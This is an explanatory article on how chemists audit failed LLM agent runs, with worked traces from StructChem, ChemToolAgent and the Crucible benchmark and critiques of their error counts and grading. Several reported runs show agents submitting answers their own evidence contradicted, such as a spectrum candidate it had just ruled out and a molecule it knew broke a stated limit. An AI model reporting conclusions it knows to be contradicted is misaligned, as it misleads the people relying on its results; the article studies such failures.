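# Expert error analysis of failed LLM agent runs in chemistry

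## What is an expert error analysis, and what does the expert read?

An expert error analysis, or audit, is a study in which people with domain knowledge read the records of tasks that an AI system failed and sort what went wrong into categories. Here the system is an agent built on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, and the tasks are chemistry problems such as identifying an unknown compound, planning a synthesis, or computing a reaction energy. Researchers usually score such agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. The score doesn't show how an agent reached a wrong answer, so someone has to read the records to find out.

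### Agents, scaffolds and traces

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a scaffold runs it in a loop and connects it to tools such as a database search, a spectrum simulator or a quantum-chemistry program. A run is one attempt at one task, from the prompt to the submitted answer. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains. Their scaffolds format the prompts, pass on the model's tool calls, add each tool's output to the conversation, and repeat until a stopping condition is met.

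They also define the loop formally. At step t, the agent's state is sₜ = (P, hₜ), where P is the task prompt and hₜ is the conversation so far. The agent chooses an action aₜ, which is a tool call, a piece of reasoning or a final answer. The environment returns an observation, the history grows, and the next step begins. The trace an auditor reads is this history at the end of the run.

Most of these chemistry studies use the loop from Google Research's *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". In each turn, the model first writes a thought, which describes how it sees the situation and what to do next. It then takes an action by naming a tool and the input for it, and whatever the tool returns is the observation. Google Research argued that such records make a model's behaviour easier to interpret and diagnose, and an audit depends on being able to do both.

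Some scaffolds leave a more readable record than others. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text, while in structured tool calling, the main alternative, it passes its tool calls through a separate channel. When experts read traces of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Ríos-García and colleagues, they marked 240 planning statements under ReAct and 34 under tool calling. The agent may have planned just as much under tool calling, since the experts could only mark the planning it wrote down.

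A complete trace holds the instructions, the tool descriptions, the agent's stated reasoning, every tool call with its inputs, every output or error message, and the final answer. In the same study, the agent averaged about 15 messages per run on spectra and about 39 per run on identifying dissolved ions. When a conversation outgrew the model's context window, the scaffold cut earlier messages, except the model's own, to 100 characters. An expert reading the full trace could therefore blame the agent for overlooking a result that was no longer in its context.

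A trace also differs from a derivation. DENDRAL, a 1965 program that inferred molecular structures from mass spectra, followed explicit rules, so the list of its steps was the inference itself. An LLM's stated reasoning is generated text, like its answer, and may or may not reflect what determined that answer.

### The chemistry in the tasks

An agent's artifact is what it submits at the end of a run, and in chemistry this is often a molecule. SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. For example, `CCO` is ethanol, and lower-case letters mark atoms in aromatic rings such as benzene. A small error in the text can turn one compound into another. `CN(C)c1ccncc1` is DMAP, a common catalyst, but moving the nitrogen one place further round the ring gives a different compound, `CN(C)c1cccnc1`. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,078 chemistry tasks, reports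 a run in which the agent failed because it wrote the second string when it meant DMAP.

Retrosynthesis means planning a synthesis backwards, from the target molecule to starting materials that chemists can buy. Structure elucidation by NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance) means identifying the molecule in a sample from its spectrum. The molecule's atoms, usually the hydrogens or carbons, give signals in the spectrum that depend on their surroundings. A quantum-chemical energy calculation uses a program to compute a molecule's energy from the positions of its nuclei and the behaviour of its electrons. Chemists use the differences between these energies to find how much energy a reaction releases or how high the energy barrier to the reaction is.

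### The five steps of an audit

Audits differ a lot in size and care, but they go through the same sequence.

1. **Grade the runs.** A program usually compares each artifact with the reference answer stored with the task. For Liu and colleagues, a reaction energy passes if it lies within 1.0 kcal/mol of the reference, and a proposed structure passes if its atoms are connected in the same way.
2. **Select some.** The 14 models in *Crucible* produced 9,587 failed answers, which is more than anyone will read closely. The experts working for Ríos-García and colleagues annotated 773 traces, in a study with more than 25,000 runs.
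3. **Read them.** Those experts used software that laid out each trace step by step and made them go through it in order. They had to label every step the agent took. They could not label prompts or tool outputs, so a faulty tool could enter the data only through the agent's reaction to it or through a free-text comment.
4. **Assign categories.** The annotator picks from a list, with labels such as "hallucination" or "wrong reasoning".
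5. **Count.** Researchers add up the labels and compare models, tasks or scaffolds. The unit matters here. Liu and colleagues give each failed answer exactly one error type, whereas a count of labelled steps lets one long, repetitive run weigh as much as several short ones.

Researchers sometimes do an expert error analysis because a score surprised them. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) brought in a chemist after their agent, which had 29 tools, mostly did worse on exam-style questions than the same models without tools.

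Some error analyses aim to decide what to fix. In one retrosynthesis run from *Crucible*, the model GLM-5.3 found ten routes, and all ten passed the benchmark's own validity check. The model then retyped the whole answer, more than 13,000 characters, and closed a bracket too early after the third route. The grader could not parse the result and gave it zero. Someone who had read the trace would let the agent submit a file, rather than try to improve its synthesis planning as the score alone would suggest.

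The run might have failed anyway, because the grader gives credit only if one of the ten routes is identical to the route in a patent. Another reason to do an audit is that a chemist can find faults in the benchmark, such as sound routes that repeatedly score zero.

### One trace, message by message

Ríos-García and colleagues print a short excerpt from a run that shows what an expert reads. The agent is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the task is to identify an unknown compound from its spectra. The agent can request measured spectra and simulate the spectrum of any candidate molecule. These tasks are hard for the agent, which had a mean score of 0.39 out of 1 at this level of difficulty under ReAct.

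Following the run takes a little NMR. In a hydrogen spectrum, each group of equivalent hydrogens gives one signal, and a chemist looks at three properties of that signal:

- its position, in parts per million (ppm), which depends on the surroundings of the hydrogens;
- its size, which is proportional to how many hydrogens there are;
- its splitting: in simple cases, n hydrogens on the neighbouring carbons split the signal into n + 1 lines.

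When a methyl group (CH₃) is attached to a carbon that carries a single hydrogen, the methyl signal has the size of three hydrogens and splits into two peaks (a doublet). The single hydrogen has three neighbouring hydrogens, so its signal splits into four peaks (a quartet).

An isopropyl group is a carbon with one hydrogen and *two* methyl groups, CH(CH₃)₂. The two methyls are equivalent, so together they give one doublet with the area of six hydrogens. The single hydrogen has six neighbours and should show seven lines.

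The agent's candidate was `CC(C)OC(=O)c1ccccc1N(C)C`, a benzene ring with an isopropyl ester group and a nitrogen carrying two methyl groups. The table compares the candidate's simulated spectrum with the measured values the agent wrote down.

| Hydrogens | Simulated for the isopropyl ester | Measured for the unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl next to the CH | 1.46 ppm, doublet, **6 H** | 1.43 ppm, doublet, **3 H** |
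| The single CH | 4.75 ppm, five lines | 5.05 ppm, quartet |
| Two methyls on nitrogen | 2.97 ppm, singlet, 6 H | 2.69 ppm, singlet, 6 H |

The simulated spectrum arrives in message 17. In message 18 the agent compares the doublets, finds six hydrogens in one and three in the other, and writes, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It adds that the data show a carbon with one methyl group, not two. Up to this point the agent reasons as a chemist would want. It then asks a tool for the candidate's molecular formula, which cannot confirm the structure because different molecules can share a formula. In message 20 it submits the isopropyl ester, explaining that "Simulations are approximations and can have errors".

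The simulated peak positions are approximate, so a gap of 0.03 ppm between simulation and experiment means nothing. The simulator also got a detail wrong, giving the isopropyl group's single CH hydrogen five lines where the rule gives seven. But an isopropyl group has six methyl hydrogens however accurate the simulator is. In the measured spectrum, the signal from the two methyls on nitrogen also stands for six hydrogens. If the compound were the isopropyl ester, the doublet would be as large as that signal, but it is half as large.

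The final message contains a second contradiction. The agent lists its "key evidence" for the isopropyl ester, and the first item is the quartet at 5.05 ppm. A quartet means three neighbouring hydrogens, so one methyl group, which is evidence against an isopropyl ester.

The published label for this run is "contradiction without repair", which means that a finding contradicts a hypothesis and no revised hypothesis follows. An automated annotation procedure assigned the label using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model the agent runs on. The printed annotation is based on the doublet and does not mention the quartet. Ríos-García and colleagues do not print the true structure or the run's score, but the spectrum is enough to rule out the agent's answer.

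It is less clear why the agent reversed its own conclusion. The reason it gave is poor. It may have had no better candidate and had to submit something, but other explanations also fit these messages. The run is also weak evidence about newer models. *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (Kamber, 2026) compares a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, with two commercial chemistry programs on this kind of problem.

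### Why the reader has to be a chemist

The isopropyl run is easy to analyze in one respect, because the agent described its mistake before making it. A careful reader who knew no chemistry could have caught that mistake, though probably not the quartet. Other traces contain no such hint.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a calculation for the wrong spin state. Electrons in a molecule mostly form pairs, but some molecules have unpaired ones, and whoever sets up a quantum-chemical calculation has to specify how many (strictly, the spin multiplicity, which is the number of unpaired electrons plus one). The program then adjusts the electrons step by step until the energy stops changing, at which point the calculation has converged. Convergence means only that the program has solved the problem as it was set up, which it can do just as readily when the spin state is wrong.

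Ordinary oxygen, O₂, has two unpaired electrons. If an agent enters zero, the calculation can still converge and give an unremarkable energy, but that energy is for an excited form of oxygen whose real energy is about 22 kcal/mol higher. That difference far exceeds the 1.0 kcal/mol tolerance, so the answer is wrong. The log may contain no warning, but a chemist who knows that oxygen has unpaired electrons can see the error in the input line.

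Liu and colleagues give the wrong spin state as a general example and do not print a run in which it happened, but they do print a run with a similar mistake. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to compute the energy barrier for a hydroxide ion displacing fluoride from fluoromethane. Its three high-level calculations all completed without error, but it had chosen a basis set (the mathematical functions from which the program builds the electrons' distribution) that lacked spread-out, or "diffuse", functions. A negative ion such as hydroxide needs them because it holds its extra electron loosely and far from the nuclei. The tool's list of options had included a suitable set.

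The agent submitted a barrier of −12.72 kcal/mol, but the reference value is −2.7, with a tolerance of 2.0. The error was its choice of basis set, in a tool call that returned no error message. Near the end of the trace, the agent mentions the functions missing from the basis set, but by then it had used the rest of its five minutes of computing time on other calculations, and it submitted the number anyway. The minus sign is correct, since the reference value is also negative, but a reader who doesn't know the chemistry would probably stop there because a negative barrier looks absurd.

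## How have chemists audited failed runs from start to finish?

Two early audits, one of GPT-4 in 2023 and one of an agent built on GPT-4o in 2024, are small enough to follow from the wrong answers to the published percentages. Newer models overtook both systems long ago, so the percentages don't describe current models. But the audits include enough scores for a reader to check the counts, and enough worked cases to check some of the labels.

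### StructChem: GPT-4 on textbook problems

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chemistry Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 229 numerical problems from college textbooks on physical and quantum chemistry. To count as correct, an answer above 1 had to be within 0.1 of the reference, and a smaller one within 5%.

Their method, StructChem, prompts GPT-4 to write down the formulas a problem needs and then reason from them step by step. GPT-4 reviews both parts several times, rates its confidence each time, and keeps the version with the highest rating. In the full method it also writes the calculation as Python code to be run, but Ouyang and colleagues left the code out for the audit to exclude the influence of outside tools. GPT-4 therefore wasn't working as an agent here, but the readers' job was much the same as in an audit of an agent.

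Three PhD students with a chemistry background reviewed what the study describes as all 113 failures. Their categories follow the two parts of the prompt.

| Part of the solution | Error type | Definition | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Irrelevant knowledge | The formula does not help to solve the problem | 25.9% |
| Formulas | Incorrect knowledge | The formula itself is wrong | 13.7% |
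| Reasoning | Reasoning error | An intermediate step is wrong | about 35% |
| Reasoning | Calculation error | The arithmetic is wrong | about 25% |

The shares add up to roughly 100%, so each failure seems to have one label.

The reaction 2N₂ + O₂ → 2N₂O shows how the error types differ. In an equilibrium constant, each concentration is raised to the power of its coefficient in the equation, so K = [N₂O]²/([N₂]²[O₂]). GPT-4 wrote K = [N₂O]/([N₂][O₂]), which is incorrect knowledge. In the same answer, it also used the wrong proportions for the reacting gases, which is a reasoning error. A formula is irrelevant if, for example, the model picks the general formula for wavelength when the problem needs de Broglie's formula for the wavelength of a moving particle.

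Ouyang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 often had the knowledge it needed but lacked a structure for using it. Whether the error shares support this depends on what caused the "irrelevant knowledge" errors, which can't be determined from the written solutions. If the model knew the right formula but failed to retrieve it, poor selection and poor reasoning together account for about 61% of the failures. If it chose the wrong formula because it didn't know which one applied, gaps in knowledge are the largest group, at about 40%.

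Some errors are also hard to classify. In one example, GPT-4 had to find the energy needed to remove an electron from H₂. It subtracted one bond energy from another and got 1.827 eV, but left out the 13.6 eV needed to ionise a hydrogen atom. The correct answer is 15.43 eV. The caption calls this a "principle error", which is not one of the four types. The missing term could count as an incorrect formula or as a missing reasoning step.

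Unlike many audits, the study has a comparison group. Ouyang and colleagues also categorized 100 randomly chosen failures of GPT-4 with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and reasoning errors were much more common among them. This gives some support to the claim that StructChem helps with reasoning in particular.

### Checking StructChem's numbers and labels

The count of 113 failures does not match the version that the students read. The published accuracies on the four problem sets imply 110 right answers and 119 failures without code, and 116 right answers and 113 failures with code. Someone may have taken the number from the wrong row of the results. The students probably read solutions without code, since a quarter of the errors were in arithmetic, which Python rarely gets wrong. A difference of six solutions would hardly change the share of each error type.

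The percentages are probably averages over the four problem sets, like the study's average accuracies. They aren't simple shares of the failures, because no whole number out of 113 or 119 gives 25.9% or 13.7%. If they are averages, a failure in the set with 18 failures counts more than twice as much as one in the set with 47. Even if 35% were a simple share of the 113 failures, its margin of error would be about plus or minus nine percentage points.

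The scores also allow a rough test of the "calculation error" label. If a quarter of the failures were purely arithmetical, having a computer do the arithmetic should have fixed around 30 of them, but the actual gain was six. Perhaps the code fixed many solutions and broke others, since adding it without worked examples in the prompt lowered average accuracy from 35% to 30%. Some of the solutions with bad arithmetic may also have had other faults that a single label didn't record.

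The one printed example of a reasoning error has a more serious problem. A two-atom molecule can rotate only at certain energies, numbered J = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it absorbs radiation when it moves up a level. The task in the example is to find the frequency for the move from J = 5 to J = 6, given that the frequency for the move from J = 2 to J = 3 is 126.4 GHz.

The energy of level J is B × J(J + 1), where B is a constant for the molecule, so the gap between level J and the next one is 2B(J + 1). The gap is 6B for the first transition and 12B for the second. The second frequency is therefore twice the first, or 252.8 GHz, which is the reference answer.

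GPT-4 wrote these same two expressions, 2B(2 + 1) and 2B(5 + 1), but the annotation marks them as the error. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the model should have calculated the first transition as a difference, 2B(3 + 1) − 2B(2 + 1). But that difference is 2B for every pair of neighbouring levels, so the molecule would absorb at 126.4 GHz in both cases, which contradicts the reference answer. The correction treats 2B(J + 1) as the energy of a level, when it is the gap between two levels. GPT-4 may have contributed to the misreading by calling the quantity E.

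These two expressions did not cause GPT-4's wrong final answer. One bad label is weak evidence about the other 112, but this example was one of only four that Ouyang and colleagues chose to print in their appendix.

### ChemToolAgent: an agent with 29 tools

Yu and colleagues audited failed runs of their agent, ChemToolAgent, from start to finish. They built it from ChemCrow, an earlier chemistry agent with 18 tools, by improving six of its tools and writing 16 new ones. Some of the tools are general, such as Python, web search and a second language model that the agent can consult. Others look up compounds, translate between names and SMILES, or predict properties such as toxicity. One tool predicts the products of a reaction, and another suggests starting materials. The agent calls the tools in a ReAct loop.

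The audit covers two sets of questions, SMolInstruct and MMLU-Chemistry. Yu and colleagues drew 50 questions for each of SMolInstruct's 14 specialised tasks. MMLU-Chemistry has 70 multiple-choice exam questions, half at high-school and half at college level. It is harder than the exams it came from because they had already removed the questions that every model answered correctly in a trial. They also tested the agent on GPQA-Chemistry, a set of 93 graduate-level questions, but the audit does not cover it.

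| Task | GPT-4o alone | ChemToolAgent with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES to systematic name | 0% | 70% |
| Predicting reaction products | 12% | 78% |
| One-step retrosynthesis | 0% | 42% |
| MMLU-Chemistry | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| GPQA-Chemistry | 40.5% | 33.8% |

The tools helped a great deal on the specialised tasks but seemed to hurt performance on the exam questions. To find out why, a chemist and two PhD students with chemistry knowledge analysed the failures of the GPT-4o version. They examined whether the fault lay in the model's reasoning, how it called the tools (which they call grounding), or the tools themselves.

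| Category | Subtype | What it covers | Printed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong knowledge or reasoning | Misapplied chemistry, or a conclusion that does not follow | Names the wrong reactant as the one that runs out |
| Reasoning | Incomplete reasoning | A necessary step is missing | Never calculates what is left over (same run) |
| Reasoning | Wrong final answer | The analysis is right but the answer is not | Rules out option B, then chooses B |
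| Reasoning | Information oversight | The agent neglects something in the question or an earlier step | Ignores that the spectrum is of carbon |
| Reasoning | Algebra error | A mistake in solving an equation | Gets a ratio of 1:9 from an equation that gives 1:6 |
| Grounding | Wrong input format | The tool cannot process the input | Puts "SMILES:" in front of a molecule |
| Tool | Wrong tool output | The tool returns something incorrect | A web search gives silicon, not calcium, the lowest electron affinity |
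| Tool | Inconsistent tool outputs | Two tools disagree | One tool predicts that a drug is safe, another reports hazards |

Tool errors made up over 99% of the 102 errors on the SMolInstruct questions, while reasoning errors made up over 90% of the 64 errors on the MMLU-Chemistry questions.

### Three cases from the audit

In the "information oversight" case, the agent was given the carbon-13 NMR signals of benzene and chloroform, 128.4 and 77.2 ppm, and asked how far apart they are in frequency on a 600 MHz spectrometer. It multiplied the 51.2 ppm difference by 600 MHz in Python, got 30.7 kHz, and chose the matching option.

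By convention, the "600 MHz" in a spectrometer's name is the frequency for hydrogen nuclei. Carbon-13 nuclei in the same magnet respond at about a quarter of that frequency, so the right answer is 7.73 kHz.

The label implies that the agent overlooked the "13C" in the question. The agent's written reasoning never mentions carbon-13, so it may have overlooked it, or it may have read "13C" without knowing the convention, which would be wrong knowledge.

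A single label can leave out much of what went wrong in a run, as an example from SMolInstruct shows. The agent had to say whether a mixture of two drugs has side effects on the liver and bile ducts. It called the right tool but put "SMILES:" in front of the molecules, and the tool rejected the input. It made the same mistake with a second tool, then stopped using the structure and asked the second language model about compounds with "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". The mixture contains no isothiazolone; the agent probably misnamed a thiadiazole ring. The language model replied with general warnings, and the agent answered yes when the reference answer was no.

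The published label, "wrong input format", fairly describes the first error. But the agent also ignored a hint when the second tool failed in the same way, and it misidentified part of a molecule. The run might have failed even with correct input, because the agent got only 70% of the side-effect questions right overall. The readers blamed tools for "over 99%" of the 102 SMolInstruct errors, so this must be the only one they did not blame on a tool.

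The scores alone also support the finding about tools. In Yu and colleagues' results, ChemToolAgent matches the best specialised models that are not language models, scoring 78% on reaction products, 42% on retrosynthesis and 70% on side effects. On these tasks the agent mostly sends the question to a predictor and returns its prediction, so it is about as accurate as the predictor. A "tool error" here is usually one of the wrong answers expected from a tool with known limits.

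At least one of the printed tool errors may not be an error. The question was whether a molecule is "classified as a hazardous substance with documented toxicity". The toxicity predictor put the probability at 7.85%. The agent then sensibly consulted a better source, a tool that uses GPT-4o to summarise entries in PubChem, a public database of compounds. The tool identified the molecule as the drug paricalcitol and reported several official hazard classes, including "fatal if swallowed", so the agent answered yes. The reference answer is no, but if the summary is accurate, yes is the better answer to the question as worded.

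### Do ChemToolAgent's counts add up?

Yu and colleagues say that the chemist analysed every question on which the agent failed. Readers can check this for SMolInstruct using the published accuracies. Three of the 14 tasks use a sliding scale with no clear line between success and failure. For the other 11, the number of failures can be calculated from the accuracy on 50 questions.

| SMolInstruct task | Accuracy | Failures out of 50 |
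|---|---|---|
| Systematic name to SMILES | 64% | 18 |
| SMILES to systematic name | 70% | 15 |
| Name or SMILES to formula (two tasks) | 100% | 0 |
| Passage into the brain | 90% | 5 |
| Toxicity | 82% | 9 |
| Activity against HIV | 94% | 3 |
| Side effects | 70% | 15 |
| Molecule from a description | 28% | 36 |
| Reaction products | 78% | 11 |
| One-step retrosynthesis | 42% | 29 |
| **Total** | | **141** |

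The audit has 102 errors, 39 fewer than the number of failures. Counting several errors per answer can't explain the gap, because that would raise the number of errors. Leaving out the task of generating a molecule from a description, the most open-ended of the 11, brings the number of failures down to 105, which is close but still doesn't match. Neither the main text nor the appendices explain the difference. It probably doesn't threaten the main finding, because even if all 39 missing failures were the agent's own fault, tools would still account for about 72% of the total. But "over 99%" describes only the errors that the readers counted, and nobody outside the project can tell how they chose them.

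On MMLU-Chemistry, the audit instead has more errors than the accuracy implies. An accuracy of 71% on 70 questions means about 20 failures, but the audit has 64 errors. This is probably because Yu and colleagues ran every question three times, and 61 of the 210 answers were wrong. The total would come to about 64 if the chemist read all 61 and gave a few of them more than one label.

At least one answer did get two labels. The question was what remains after 1.0 g of rubidium reacts with 1.0 g of bromine. The agent correctly worked out that the rubidium needs 0.00585 mol of bromine and that the vessel contains more than that. Its first error was to conclude that the bromine runs out first, when the rubidium does. Its second was that it never calculated how much of anything would be left. Doing this for rubidium would have given a negative amount, which might have exposed the first error.

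If the 64 errors do come from three runs, they are less informative than they look. The 61 wrong answers could come from as few as 21 different questions, with the agent making much the same mistake on a question in each run.

### Why did the exam scores fall?

Yu and colleagues observed that the agent scored lower than GPT-4o alone, and that nearly all its errors on exam questions were reasoning errors. They describe these as "delicate mistakes" partway through a solution, not wrong overall methods. The rubidium run fits that description well.

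They then offer two explanations, which they label as hypotheses. The first is that cognitive load makes the model lose track of the problem, because it has to understand the question, choose tools and interpret their output in a longer and messier context. The second is that tool outputs are sometimes wrong or conflict with what the model has learned, which confuses it.

Yu and colleagues write that the agent "appears more prone to such delicate mistakes" than models without tools, but the audit cannot support this claim by itself. Showing it would require sorting the base model's failures in the same way. GPT-4o alone got 41 of its 210 answers wrong, and the study reports no audit of them, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had sorted a sample of plain GPT-4's failures. If most of those 41 were also small slips in an otherwise sound method, then GPT-4o usually fails exam questions this way,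 and the tools only made such slips more frequent.

There is some other evidence for the first hypothesis. When Yu and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt, the scores of the models alone changed little, but the GPT-4o agent rose from 71.0% to 75.7% and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent from 70.0% to 82.9%. Claude alone scored 78.6% with the examples, so tools do not always lower exam scores. The examples may have lightened the agent's load, as Yu and colleagues suggest, or they may just have taught it how to use its tools.

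The second hypothesis fits the labels less well. At most six of the 64 errors on the exam questions were tool or grounding errors. In the run where the agent ruled out option B and then chose it, the agent had called no tools, so no tool output could have confused it. A correct but distracting output could still lead to bad reasoning, but the published categories don't include that kind of error. Separating these explanations would require new runs with tools removed or outputs changed.

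Yu and colleagues acknowledge some of the study's limits. They tested only two base models, and their tasks may not represent real chemical work. They also note that one expert and two students did the error analysis on a small scale, which could introduce bias and miss variation in the types or frequency of errors.

### Chemistry scores since then

The graduate-level questions came from GPQA, a benchmark that no longer separates strong models. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on it in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

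More recent tests are closer to research. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, published on November 20, 2026, introduces MedChemBench, which tests how well models read molecular structures, interpret experimental results and choose which compounds to test next. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%, according to a Chinese news report on the release, 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026).

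One task was to assemble a molecule from given parts while keeping an 18-atom ring. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten times, producing a ring of only 15 atoms, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded all ten times. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for structures but only about half for choosing compounds and for predicting numerical properties. A medicinal chemist is still needed to work out why a model preferred the wrong compound, although a program can count the atoms in a ring.

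## Was the run really a failure?

An audit takes its list of failed runs from the grader. If a reference answer is wrong, or is only one of several right answers, the list includes runs that did not fail. The annotator still has to choose a category for each of these runs, and the categories usually describe mistakes by the agent or its tools. This is probably why ChemToolAgent's defensible answer about the drug paricalcitol was labeled a "tool error".

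### How Crucible grades an answer

Liu and colleagues publish their grading rules in enough detail to show where a sound answer can lose.

| Task in Crucible | What the agent submits | What earns full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrosynthesis | Up to 10 routes | One route is identical to the patent's |
| Reaction conditions | Up to 10 sets of reagents, solvents and temperature | One set matches every recorded substance, with the temperature within 10 °C |
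| Reaction yield | A percentage | Within 10 percentage points of the measurement |
| Turning a written procedure into a protocol | Substances, amounts, conditions and work-up steps | All of them match the record (partial credit is possible) |
| Conformer or reaction energy | A number | Within 1.0 kcal/mol |
| Reaction barrier | A number | Within 2.0 kcal/mol |
| Structure elucidation | Up to 3 molecules | The first has the right connectivity |
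| Molecular design | One molecule | It meets every stated requirement |

Of these tasks, only molecular design accepts any answer that meets the task's requirements. The others are scored by comparing the artifact with a stored reference. Liu and colleagues use programs to apply all the rules because they distrust language models as judges. The same answer therefore always gets the same mark, but a program that relies on stored references can't recognise a good answer that isn't among them.

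### Several right answers, one on file

Most drug-like molecules can be made in many ways, and a patent describes the one its inventors chose. For one target in Crucible, a search tool gave GLM-5.3-Flash 501 complete routes. The agent submitted ten and got full credit because the third matched the patent's exactly. The first three routes differed only in the reagent that supplies one carbon atom to close a ring, so if the agent had submitted only the first two, it would have scored zero for nearly the same chemistry.

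The reference for this task is doubtful. It gives the reagent as `CCOC(O)O`, which Liu and colleagues describe as ethyl carbonate. But the string represents a molecule with two OH groups on the same carbon, which would readily lose water and turn into ethyl formate. The entry is probably a garbled record of triethyl orthoformate, a standard reagent for closing this kind of ring. The agent could match it because the benchmark's list of purchasable materials contains the string and the search tool proposed it. A chemist working by hand would probably have written triethyl orthoformate and been marked wrong.

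The best model scored only 0.31 on retrosynthesis. Both DeepSeek models lost more credit for valid routes that differed from the patent than for unusable routes. A route counted as valid if a program found no fault in its steps and found every starting material in the stock list. Nobody has run these routes in a laboratory, so a chemist still has to judge them. Liu and colleagues classify them as "valid but not the reference", a category that also includes isomers with the right formula, which are wrong answers.

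Reaction conditions raise the same difficulty. In the run where an agent miswrote the catalyst DMAP, the task was to attach a protecting group to a lactam, and the reference was DMAP in the solvent THF. The agent's third proposal was DMAP in dichloromethane, another common choice for this reaction. Even if the agent had written DMAP correctly, that proposal would have failed because of the solvent, and only its tenth and last proposal would have matched. Allowing ten guesses reduces this problem, but an agent can easily use all ten on reasonable conditions that the inventors didn't happen to use.

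### Faulty references and what cleaning removes

Crucible's reaction conditions and protocols come from the Open Reaction Database. A program extracted the database's patent records from text and made mistakes, such as labelling palladium, a metal catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions. An agent that correctly named palladium as the catalyst would fail if graded against one of these records.

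Liu and colleagues reduced about 1.8 million source records across all their datasets to 1,078 test tasks. They removed records with missing fields, 52,940 reactions with conflicting reported conditions, and 24,536 reactions whose input already contained a molecule the agent was supposed to name. They kept the published reference answers, converting only formats and units.

Removing conflicting records is sensible, but it can't find an error in a record that has nothing to conflict with. Some of the conflicts may also not have been errors, since one reaction can work in two solvents. Each remaining reaction has one recorded answer, but many may have other right answers. A later automated check confirmed that the grader gives full credit to each reference answer. This check can catch a broken grader but not a wrong reference answer, because the answer is only compared with itself.

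In one of the printed protocol cases, a patent describes filtering off a solid, washing it with ether and drying it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash listed stirring, filtration, washing and drying, but the reference has only filtration and washing, so the agent scored 0.92. The stirring step is debatable, because the agent had already entered the hour of stirring as the reaction time, but the drying is in the patent text. Liu and colleagues count every answer below full score as a failure, so their error analysis includes protocols like this one along with useless ones.

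In the second case, the chemists heated a mixture for 30 minutes at 200 °C, then for 18 hours at 160 °C, then for another 24 hours at 160 °C after adding more reagent. The reference answer lists only 200 °C. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answered 160 °C and got no credit for the conditions, although the mixture spent 42 of its 42.5 hours at that temperature.

The same run also contains a real error. The agent wrote a SMILES for 2,6-dimethylmorpholine that lacks the ring's oxygen atom, and it didn't notice that the formula a tool returned had no oxygen either. An expert should record this mistake and not count the temperature as an error, because the score alone doesn't separate the two.

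Agents sometimes allow for a bad reference, which can make them fail. GLM-5.3-Flash had to measure how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein in a simulation. Such simulations use a box whose opposite sides connect, so a protein that crosses an edge looks split in the saved coordinates until someone rejoins it. The agent noticed this and computed the movement both ways, getting at most 0.23 nm with the protein rejoined and about 2.2 nm without. It then submitted the uncorrected series, reasoning that the benchmark's own script "might or might not" make the correction. The reference used the corrected series. This was a real failure, but the agent knew the relevant science and guessed wrong about which series the grader expected.

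### Near misses

In Crucible's simulation tasks, values outside the tolerance make up about 78% of the failures. For most models, more than half of these values are within twice the tolerance. For a reaction energy, that means an error between 1 and 2 kcal/mol.

The limit of 1.0 kcal/mol is a convention in quantum chemistry because, at room temperature, an error of that size changes a calculated equilibrium constant by a factor of about five. The exact cutoff is still arbitrary. Suppose two agents use the same method on two similar reactions, and one passes with an error of 0.9 kcal/mol while the other fails with 1.1. A chemist who reads only the failed trace will look for a mistake and may well blame the basis set, although the successful run used it too. When a run narrowly misses the limit, the expert should look at passing runs with the same method before naming a cause.

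A hard limit can also be more precise than the prediction it applies to. GLM-5.3-Flash, asked to improve a drug candidate, submitted a molecule whose predicted permeability through a layer of gut cells was −5.1418 on a logarithmic scale. The minimum was −5.1288, so the predicted permeability was about 3% too low, a shortfall far smaller than the expected uncertainty in such a prediction. The zero score is fair because the agent submitted the molecule despite having information that it broke a stated rule, and it had tool calls left. But a medicinal chemist would have little reason to reject the molecule over such a small shortfall.

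### Notation, tautomers and stereochemistry

A molecule can have several SMILES strings. `CCO` and `OCC` are both ethanol, but a grader that compared raw text would treat them as different. Crucible avoids this by converting the substances in reaction conditions to canonical SMILES, a standard spelling for each structure.

That doesn't settle every case, because some compounds exist as tautomers, forms that turn into each other when a hydrogen atom moves. A bottle of 2-pyridone also contains some 2-hydroxypyridine, but ordinary canonicalisation leaves them with different strings, `O=c1cccc[nH]1` and `Oc1ccccn1`. An agent could therefore name the right substance and fail because the record shows the other form.

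For structure elucidation, Crucible compares the first block of the InChIKey, a code computed from the structure. This block is the same for both forms of 2-pyridone, although it differs for some other pairs of tautomers. It also omits stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, so a molecule and its mirror image count as equal. That is reasonable here because mirror images have the same ordinary NMR spectrum. In a task about making a single mirror-image form of a drug, the same rule would count the wrong form as correct.

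### How often are chemistry references wrong?

Crucible has no published error rate for its references. The best-studied case of reference errors is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions, 7% of them in chemistry and 11% in biology and medicine. Models answer these questions directly instead of working as agents, but grading also depends on a stored answer.

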